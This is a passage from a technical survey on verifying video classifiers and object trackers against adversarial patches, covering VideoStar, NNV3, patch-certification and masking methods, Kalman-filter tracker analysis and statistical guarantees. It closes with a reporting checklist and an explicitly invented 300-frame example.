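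### Keeping the link between frames in later layers

VideoStar, from Sasaki, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Verification of Video Classification Neural Networks*, can keep the link between frames after the first layer. It describes all the possible clips as

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m, with Pα ≤ q.

Here c is the clean clip, and each generator v_i is a clip showing one way the video can change. The numbers α_i determine how much of each change is present, and the inequality limits them. If a pixel must change by the same amount in every frame, v_i has a 1 at that pixel in every frame and 0 everywhere else. If a shadow halves the change in the middle frame, v_i has 0.5 at that pixel in the middle frame instead.

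This notation can therefore describe a panel whose appearance changes, if the manufacturer knows how it changes. Blur and dimming fit easily because both combine or scale pixel values. But the generators have to match what the camera records, and Yuan and Zhang's photographs showed how much a patch's real appearance can differ from the predicted one.

A convolution is easy to apply to such a set. VeriVITAL's *ImageStar & VolumeStar*, part of the software's documentation, explains that the program convolves c and each generator and leaves the constraints unchanged. The same α_i still controls the change in every frame, so the result is exact. ReLU is harder because it treats positive and negative numbers differently. The program either splits the set into cases, which can become extremely numerous, or encloses the result in a somewhat larger set.

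VideoStar is slow because finding each neuron's limits in such a set requires solving two optimisation problems. Varghese and colleagues compared VideoStar with STBP on 215 clips of German traffic signs, each made by repeating a photograph 16 times with slight movement. They took VideoStar's figures from the VideoStar paper.

| Largest change | VideoStar: clips verified | VideoStar: time per clip | STBP with sampling: clips reported as robust | STBP with sampling: time per clip |
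|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 level | 91.16% | 222 s | 99.98% | 0.10 s |
| 2 levels | 74.88% | 460 s | 93.1% | 0.13 s |
| 3 levels | 57.21% | 1,044 s | 91.2% | 0.17 s |

The STBP figures are not certificates, because STBP only samples the network's scores. It encloses the first-layer ranges in an ellipsoid, runs the rest of the network on random points from the ellipsoid's surface, and records the highest and lowest scores. Varghese and colleagues state that a finite sample gives only an estimate, and they don't report how many of these clips the sound versions certify. The networks also differed. The 99.98% figure can't be a share of 215 clips, because missing even one would give 99.5%.

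The estimate could be far too optimistic. Suppose the later layers just added up 10,000 first-layer outputs. With 75 random points, the number used in the MNIST tests, the largest shift found would typically be about 2.4% of the largest that the ranges allow. Sampling more points wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the paper's theorem for this version assumes that the extreme scores occur on the surface. Two ReLUs can compute −|z|, which between −1 and 1 is highest in the middle. A manufacturer could use the sampling version to look for failures, but shouldn't quote its results as a guarantee.

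The sound versions probably have the speed advantage too, since Varghese and colleagues report that these take no longer than the sampling version. The comparison doesn't show how many clips the sound versions would certify in that time.

VideoStar is now part of a larger verification program that Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) describe in *NNV3*. They tested it on ten four-frame MNIST clips and verified seven at each limit of one, two and three levels, in 35 to 38 seconds per clip on average. The other three were undecided because the enclosing set was too large. Longer clips and larger frames need more generators and more memory. If every value in a UCF-101 clip could change independently, the set would need 92,160 generators. An 11-by-11-pixel panel whose three colour values per pixel are tied across frames would need only 363, so the shared threat model could help VideoStar more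 than it helps STBP.

NNV3 also includes a check for networks too large for an exact analysis, such as the object detector TinyYOLO. The program runs the detector on 9,230 randomly changed images and uses the results to estimate a set of outputs. With at least 99.9% confidence, a new image drawn at random in the same way has at least a 99.9% chance of giving an output inside the set. Tumlin and colleagues tested three properties with changes limited to one level, and all three passed in about two minutes each. The check is useful against noise, but it provides no certificate against a patch because an attacker can search for the exceptions.

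### Guarantees for changes in motion

Tumlin and colleagues identify only one earlier formal verification of video classifiers, Wu and Kwiatkowska's *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (2019). The networks it covers extract features from each frame and pass them to a recurrent network, which reads them in order and retains information from earlier frames. The attacker can change the optical flow, the estimated movement of each pixel between frames, by a limited amount.

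Wu and Kwiatkowska look for the maximum safe radius, the distance from the clip's optical flow to the nearest flow that changes the label. Because there are infinitely many possible flows, they check a grid of them and use a Lipschitz constant to rule out a change of label between grid points. They treat the search as a game in which one player chooses a frame's flow and the other chooses how to change it. The search gives a lower bound on the radius, within which no flow changes the label, and an upper bound, at which it has found a flow that does.

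For one UCF-101 clip, the two bounds were 52.95 and 5,670.31, so the true safe radius could be anywhere between two values that differ by a factor of more than 100. The gap is partly because the network was much larger than those in the STBP tests. A tighter bound still wouldn't protect the truck, because limiting changes in motion doesn't limit the colours on a panel that moves with it.

### Letting the proof search for the patch

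STBP needs a chosen region, and checking many possible regions can take a long time. Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, avoid this for single images by including the patch's position in the proof. They divide the image into fixed groups of pixels and let the attacker change at most k groups, with the change δ_g in each group limited to a Euclidean length of ε.

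Choosing the worst k groups is slow because there are so many combinations. Nakagawa and colleagues replace the choice with a limit on the total:

Σ‖δ_g‖ ≤ kε.

Every permitted attack satisfies this condition, so a proof under it also covers the original attacker. The condition also allows some additional attacks that spread small changes over many groups, but on images of 5 by 5 pixels, this raised the worst-case score by only 0.34% on average. For the largest of four tiny networks, the calculation took 0.08 seconds instead of 116.

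The method handles the network itself with semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices. The matrix contains the products of all pairs of values in the network, so it retains some of the dependence between neurons that IBP discards. The method then drops the condition that the products come from one consistent set of values. This makes the problem solvable and, again, only enlarges the set of attacks covered.

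On full-size MNIST images, the method verified 91% of 100 images for an adversarially trained network with two layers of 20 neurons, compared with 70% for the best older method. But the older methods allowed changes across the whole image, so part of the difference comes from the threat model. For a larger network with ordinary training, two of the older methods verified 84%, while this method verified 69%. Each test ruled out a change to only one specified wrong label, whereas certifying an image's label requires ruling out all nine.

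As with STBP, the permitted changes are small. The 91% applies to one group of four pixels with ε = 0.1, while a full-contrast change to four pixels has a length of 2. The fixed groups are another limitation, because a two-by-two-pixel patch that straddles a corner of the grid touches four groups, so the proof would need k = 4.

The position search would be useful for video, where a group could contain the panel's pixels in every frame. But the matrix grows with the square of the number of values, and the inputs of one UCF-101 clip alone would require 8.5 billion entries. Tying the frames and fixing the pixels outside the truck would remove most of these, but not the entries for the neurons. Nakagawa and colleagues tested only small, fully connected networks and left faster solvers for future work.

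None of these methods can yet verify the learned-memory trackers that Bouzidi and colleagues attacked. Those trackers rely on attention, an operation that sets how strongly each part of the input influences the others. STBP has no exact bounds for attention, and NNV3 doesn't support it.

### Masking a whole clip

For a full-contrast panel, masking may be a better approach even when the network reads a clip. PatchCleanser's proof requires only that some mask removes everything the attacker can change, regardless of what the classifier does with its input. If each mask blanks out the same part of all 30 frames, and one of the masks covers the panel throughout, the proof works for a clip as it does for an image. The certificate would then cover the free-patch attacker, because the panel may have any content and that content may change from frame to frame.

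The drawback is a larger mask. Under the claim for the truck, the attacker controls a square 56 pixels wide at 400 metres. If the truck drifts by up to four pixels in any direction within the crop, the mask has to be 64 pixels wide in a 120-pixel crop. When the crop is enlarged to 224 pixels, PatchCleanser's usual image width, the mask becomes about 119 pixels wide, close to the size at which PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on photographs approaches zero. With 36 masks, certification would also take 666 runs of the clip network, one for each mask and each pair of masks.

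A clip network might cope better than an image classifier because it can also use how the truck's visible parts move, but none of these papers tests that. The crop, like the window for ObjectSeeker's lines, also has to be fixed or come from something the panel can't influence, such as the drone's navigation data.

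## Judging a whole tracking system

The operator needs a statement about the detector, the association step and the filter working together. The closest published work to a verified surveillance tracker is *Formal Verification of Robustness and Resilience of Learning-Enabled State Estimation Systems*, in which Huang and colleagues analysed convolutional networks and a Kalman filter as one system. Their attacker makes small changes to the image rather than using patches, so the results don't apply to the truck's panel, though part of the method could apply to it.

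### How the aerial tracker works

The footage comes from a six-lens aircraft camera that covers about 35 square kilometres at 1.25 frames per second. The images are 12,000 by 10,000 pixels, and each vehicle is smaller than 10 by 10 pixels. The tracker lines up the last few frames and subtracts the background, which leaves the things that moved. A truck that stopped would therefore disappear from the result within a few frames, even without an attack. A network then takes a window of 21 by 21 pixels from the current frame and the three before it, and classifies whether the window contains a moving vehicle. When vehicles are close together, a second network locates each one.

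The Kalman filter follows one vehicle. It accepts the detection nearest to its prediction if the distance between them is within a limit that grows with the filter's uncertainty. If no detection is within that limit, the track coasts, meaning it continues on the filter's prediction alone.

The attacker can alter the pixels around a vehicle until the network stops detecting it. The size of the attack is the Euclidean distance between the original and altered pixels. To make the filter accept the third-nearest detection, the attacker has to hide the two nearer ones, and the changes needed to hide both count toward the attack's size. The attacker knows the filter's settings but can't create or move a detection.

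### Searching every track the attacker can cause

Huang and colleagues treat the filter's estimate and its uncertainty together as a state. Each state has one transition for every detection the attacker could make the filter accept, labelled with the effort the attacker needs. Following all the transitions through the attacked frames gives a tree that contains every track the attacker can cause.

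They define two properties on this tree. Robustness is about how much it costs to push the track away from its normal path. Let sₖ be the estimate in frame k without an attack, s̃ₖ the estimate with one, and φ the total cost. The search solves

minimise φ, subject to Σₖ ‖sₖ − s̃ₖ‖ > ε₁,

and the system passes if the cheapest such attack costs more than a chosen threshold. Resilience is about recovery:

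minimise maxₖ ‖sₖ − s̃ₖ‖, subject to ‖s_e − s̃_e‖ > ε₂,

where e is the last frame. The answer is the smallest temporary error from which the track fails to return.

They prove that both problems are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Their algorithm builds the tree level by level and stores each state to avoid computing it twice, but the number of states still grows very fast. In their main example, an attack on three frames gave 17 possible tracks, including the normal one. If the tree kept growing at that rate, an attack on 60 frames would give 17²⁰, or about 4 × 10²⁴, tracks. The experiments used short attacks on tracks of at most 20 frames.

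These are five of the 17 tracks. The distances are in pixels, with limits of 120 for the total error and 1 for the final error.

| Attack cost | Total error | Largest error | Final error | Within the robustness limit? | Recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.10 | 24.75 | 14.53 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| 6.81 | 530.24 | 53.65 | 53.65 | No | No |
| 11.65 | 5,467.95 | 936.98 | 936.98 | No | No |
| 12.63 | 7.23 | 4.42 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
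| 20.01 | 138.59 | 30.51 | 0.06 | No | Yes |

Of the 16 attacked tracks, eight broke the robustness limit and six never recovered. The smallest attack that broke the limit measured 6.81. The track in the last row strayed too far in total but came back, which shows why the two properties are separate. The filter often recovers because one wrong detection doesn't reverse its estimate of the vehicle's direction. In another scene, a track that had jumped to a vehicle in the opposite lane was back on its target four frames after the attack.

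The true minimum may be lower than 6.81, because DeepFool and DeepConcolic, the two programs used to find small changes that fool the network, can miss smaller ones. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attack algorithm would measure the minimum more accurately. Their search covers every choice of which detections disappear, but not every pixel change that could make them disappear. A sound version would need a certified lower bound on the size of the change needed to remove each detection.

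The search could be adapted to a panel, although they don't do this. The program would allow the truck to be hidden only in uncertified frames, and would look for any sequence of hidden and visible frames on which the track leaves the truck. A gap of 40 uncertified frames has 2⁴⁰ such sequences, about a trillion, so the program would have to merge similar states. It would also have to allow for false boxes, and for certified boxes that are some way off the truck.

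### What the redesign fixed

Huang and colleagues added two safeguards to the tracker. One is a monitor that raises an alarm whenever the Kalman filter's uncertainty about position increases. In normal tracking this uncertainty shrinks and then levels off, so an increase means the filter has found no detection to accept. The other gives neighbouring vehicles their own Kalman filters. If an attack hides the target, its track can no longer take over a neighbour's detection, because that detection is already assigned to the neighbour's filter.

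On the same scene, the two safeguards together removed all 16 attacked tracks, and the paper lists the cost of a successful attack as infinite. This result is weaker than it sounds because the monitor removes a track by raising an alarm, which tells the operator that something is wrong but doesn't recover the vehicle's position. An ordinary missed detection could also trigger the alarm, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate. The infinite cost also assumes that the attacker can't create a box. A false box near the prediction that no other filter had claimed would keep the uncertainty low while pulling the track away.

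Resilience did not improve, because once the track has moved to another vehicle, the filter has lost its information about the original one. Huang and colleagues suggest using the original vehicle's appearance or the road network to find it again. They also found that the extra filters helped less on bends, where the constant-velocity prediction is poor.

### What testing the same tracker found

Sun and colleagues had earlier tested this tracker without trying to prove anything about it. They used DeepConcolic to make the networks miss the target in one to four successive frames of tracks up to 30 frames long. As in the later study, they made small changes to the image rather than adding patches.

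Some of the distorted tracks returned to normal. Timing also mattered. Attacking frames 5 and 6 of one track did more damage than attacking frames 11 and 12. In another case, attacking frames 9 and 10 pushed the track further off course than attacking frames 9, 10 and 11. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the rest of the system. The longer attack may have done less damage because attacking frame 11 also hid the wrong vehicle that the track would otherwise have followed.

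These results are example tracks, without rates, so it isn't clear how common the effects are. But one example is enough to show that a tester can't assume the longest attack is the worst. Tests of a panel also have to cover cases where it fools the detector in only some frames.

### Prediction sets with a probability guarantee

Some trackers come with guarantees that look like certificates but assume that nobody is attacking. Li, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Towards PAC Multi-Object Detection and Tracking*, make the tracker output a set of possible answers, large enough to include the right one with high probability. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". If C is the rule that produces the sets, the guarantee is

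P(error rate of C ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

The error rate is the share of cases where the set omits the right answer, and δ is the chance that an unlucky calibration sample makes the rule too strict.

For calibration, the system scores the right answers in a sample of labelled examples. It then picks the highest score threshold that excludes at most a small number of those answers, a limit calculated from the binomial distribution. With ε = 0.005 and δ = 0.01, the sample must contain at least 919 examples, even if the threshold excludes none of their right answers.

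For tracking, an answer is a link between two boxes in adjacent frames, scored by their IoU. Li and colleagues calibrated on the first half of six pedestrian videos and tested on the second half. With the limit on missed links set at 0.5%, their sets of links missed 0.4% of the true links, while choosing the best-overlapping box missed 1.2%. When they used their detector's sets of boxes instead of the true boxes, they had to add the detector's limit to the limit for links. The combined limit was 20.5%, and the measured miss rate was 5.1%.

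These rates are per link, and a 300-frame track has 299 links. If links failed independently at the measured 0.4%, the sets would contain every true link of such a track 30% of the time. At 5.1%, the chance would be about one in six million.

The guarantee also requires the calibration examples and the new ones to be independent draws from the same source. Neighbouring video frames are hardly independent, but an attacker causes a much bigger problem. Suppose the manufacturer calibrates on thousands of ordinary trucks and the panel then pushes the right link below the threshold in every frame. The guarantee doesn't cover this attack because it applies only to trucks like those in the sample. Adding patched trucks to the sample would extend the guarantee to patterns chosen in the same way, but not to the worst pattern an attacker could find.

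A system can also have a low average error rate while failing completely on one object. If the truck accounts for one link in 1,000, missing all of the truck's links would add only 0.1 percentage points to the error rate.

### A failure alarm with a limit on false alarms

Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans (2026), in *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, published in February, guarantee something different: an alarm that rarely goes off while tracking is good. In each frame t the system computes a quality score Mₜ between 0 and 1. The user sets the lowest acceptable score, ε, and the system keeps a running measure of evidence that tracking has failed:

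Xₜ = (1 + λ₁(ε − M₁)) × … × (1 + λₜ(ε − Mₜ)).

Each λ controls how strongly a score changes the evidence X, and the system sets it using only earlier frames. Scores below ε make X grow, and the alarm goes off when X reaches 1/α. If the expected score never falls below ε, the probability that the alarm ever goes off is at most α, however long the video is.

In the version they tested most, the score measures how well the track's box fits the true one, and ε is 0.55. If the track has drifted 186 pixels along the road from a truck 100 pixels long, the score is 0.35. With λ at its maximum of 0.91, each frame then multiplies X by 1.18, so X rises from 1 to the alarm level of 10 in 14 frames, or about half a second.

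The tests covered two single-object trackers and 50 videos from each of four collections. False alarms stayed below the 10% limit, and the average delay before a correct alarm ranged from 0.9 to 5.9 seconds. That limit applies to each run of the test, so a system that restarted the test every ten seconds could average 36 false alarms an hour and still meet the guarantee.

The operator doesn't have the true box, so a deployed system would have to use the tracker's own confidence as the score. The theorem still holds, but it then applies to confidence rather than accuracy. Monroy Muñoz and colleagues show a video of a sheep in which the tracker drifts off its target while its peak confidence stays high, so the alarm based on that score never goes off. An attacker could aim for the same result with a panel that draws the track to a false box the tracker follows confidently. No score would then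 fall below ε, so X would never rise above 1 and the alarm could not go off. A panel could also lower the tracker's confidence while the track is still correct, and any resulting alarms would be false to the operator but not by the theorem's definition.

The false-alarm limit itself doesn't need independent frames, so this test suits video better than the prediction sets do. But the test sets no limit on missed failures, which the operator has most reason to fear from a panel.

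### What a report has to state

A search of recent preprints on 6 December 2026 found no end-to-end certificate for tracking under a persistent patch. The nearest result was *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which certifies classifiers that list all the kinds of object in an image. It guarantees minimum precision and recall against any patch in its threat model but, like the other classifier certificates, provides no object position for the tracker to use. The search also returned the classifier certificate by Zhou and colleagues and the attacks on learned-memory trackers by Bouzidi and colleagues. The search was limited, so an end-to-end tracking certificate may exist elsewhere.

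Until one appears, anyone judging a whole tracking system has to combine separate pieces of evidence. The checklist below is based on the ways a tracking guarantee can fail, not on a published standard.

| Item | What the manufacturer must state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Number of patches, where they may be, whether their content can change between frames, and which camera disturbances are excluded | A proof against patches far from the target gets quoted for a panel on its roof |
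| Patch size by range | Size in metres, margin in pixels, focal length and the ranges covered | The panel outgrows the certified region as the drone approaches |
| Longest uncertified gap | The figure for each clip, with H and R | A high average hides a gap long enough to lose the track |
| Association rule | Minimum overlap, certified overlap, and limits on acceleration and camera movement | The detector finds the truck but the tracker doesn't match it |
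| False and shifted boxes | Any proven limit on their number, position and duration, or a statement that there is none | The track leaves the truck while every frame is certified |
| Frame rate | The rate at which the tracker and the defence run in the field | A 30-frame gap lasts one second at 30 frames per second but three seconds at 10 |
| Attacks on the defence | How many patterns the testers tried, what they knew about the defence, and every failure | The defence looks strong because nobody tried to get around it |

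### An invented 300-frame track

This example is invented, and its certification rates are far higher than any published detector achieves against a panel on the target. A drone flies towards the truck, closing the distance from 400 to 300 metres in 300 frames at 30 frames per second. As before, the truck is 5 metres long, the panel is 2 metres square and the focal length is 8,000 pixels. The tracker uses H = 6, R = 60 and a minimum IoU of 0.3. The defence runs on every frame.

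The manufacturer reports certified boxes in 260 frames, each with an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box. The certificates cover one patch of 64 by 64 pixels, centred anywhere on the truck. The only uncertified gap is frames 61 to 100. The testers also tried 40 patterns designed with full knowledge of the defence.

The patch size is too small for part of the clip. With a margin of 8 pixels on each side, the panel needs a square of 56 pixels at 400 metres and 64 pixels at 333 metres. The drone reaches 333 metres in frame 200, so the certificates for the last 100 frames don't cover this panel, and the longest gap is 100 frames instead of 40. If the manufacturer repeats the calculation with the right sizes and can certify every fourth frame in that stretch, the total is 185 certified frames and the longest gap is 40 again.

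A gap of 40 frames is short enough for R = 60, but only if the truck's box in frame 101 matches the track. Because the certified IoU is only 0.5, the prediction has to be within 0.56 metres (about 12 pixels) of the truck. Braking at 0.6 metres per second squared during the gap would use up that allowance. The truck keeps a steady speed in this clip, so braking isn't a problem.

The attacker can still break the match. A certified IoU of 0.5 allows the box in frame 60 to be 35 pixels ahead of the truck. If the filter adds half of that error to the position and a fifth to the speed, the prediction for frame 101 is about 300 pixels too far ahead. The truck's box doesn't match the prediction, and the tracker deletes the old track in frame 120. Capping the filter's corrections at 3 pixels would reduce the error to about 26 pixels, which is still too large for a match.

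None of the 40 test patterns made the tracker lose the truck. If the testers had drawn them at random from some larger set, this would give 95% confidence that fewer than 7.2% of the patterns in that set would do so. One pattern made the detector report a second vehicle beside the truck in eight consecutive frames, and with H = 6 the tracker created a track for it.

| Property | Verdict | Reason |
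|---|---|---|
| Detected in this frame | Proved in 185 of 300 frames | The corrected certificates cover the panel in these frames |
| Track not deleted | Not proved | The gap is short enough for R, but a shifted box can prevent the match after it |
| Identity kept | Not proved | The old track can be deleted, and 40 successful tests don't rule that out |
| Position error bounded | Not proved | The error can reach about 300 pixels by frame 101 |
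| No false track created | Failed | One tested pattern created a false track |

Certifying the frames in the gap to the same standard would not change the middle three verdicts. After the shifted box in frame 60, the prediction for frame 61 is 24.5 pixels too far ahead. If the certified box in frame 61 is 35 pixels behind the truck, its IoU with the prediction is 0.28, so the tracker rejects it. The manufacturer needs to tighten the boxes before certifying more frames. To get the track across the existing gap, it would have to prove that the box in frame 60 is within about 1.4 pixels of the truck, even if every earlier box was exact.
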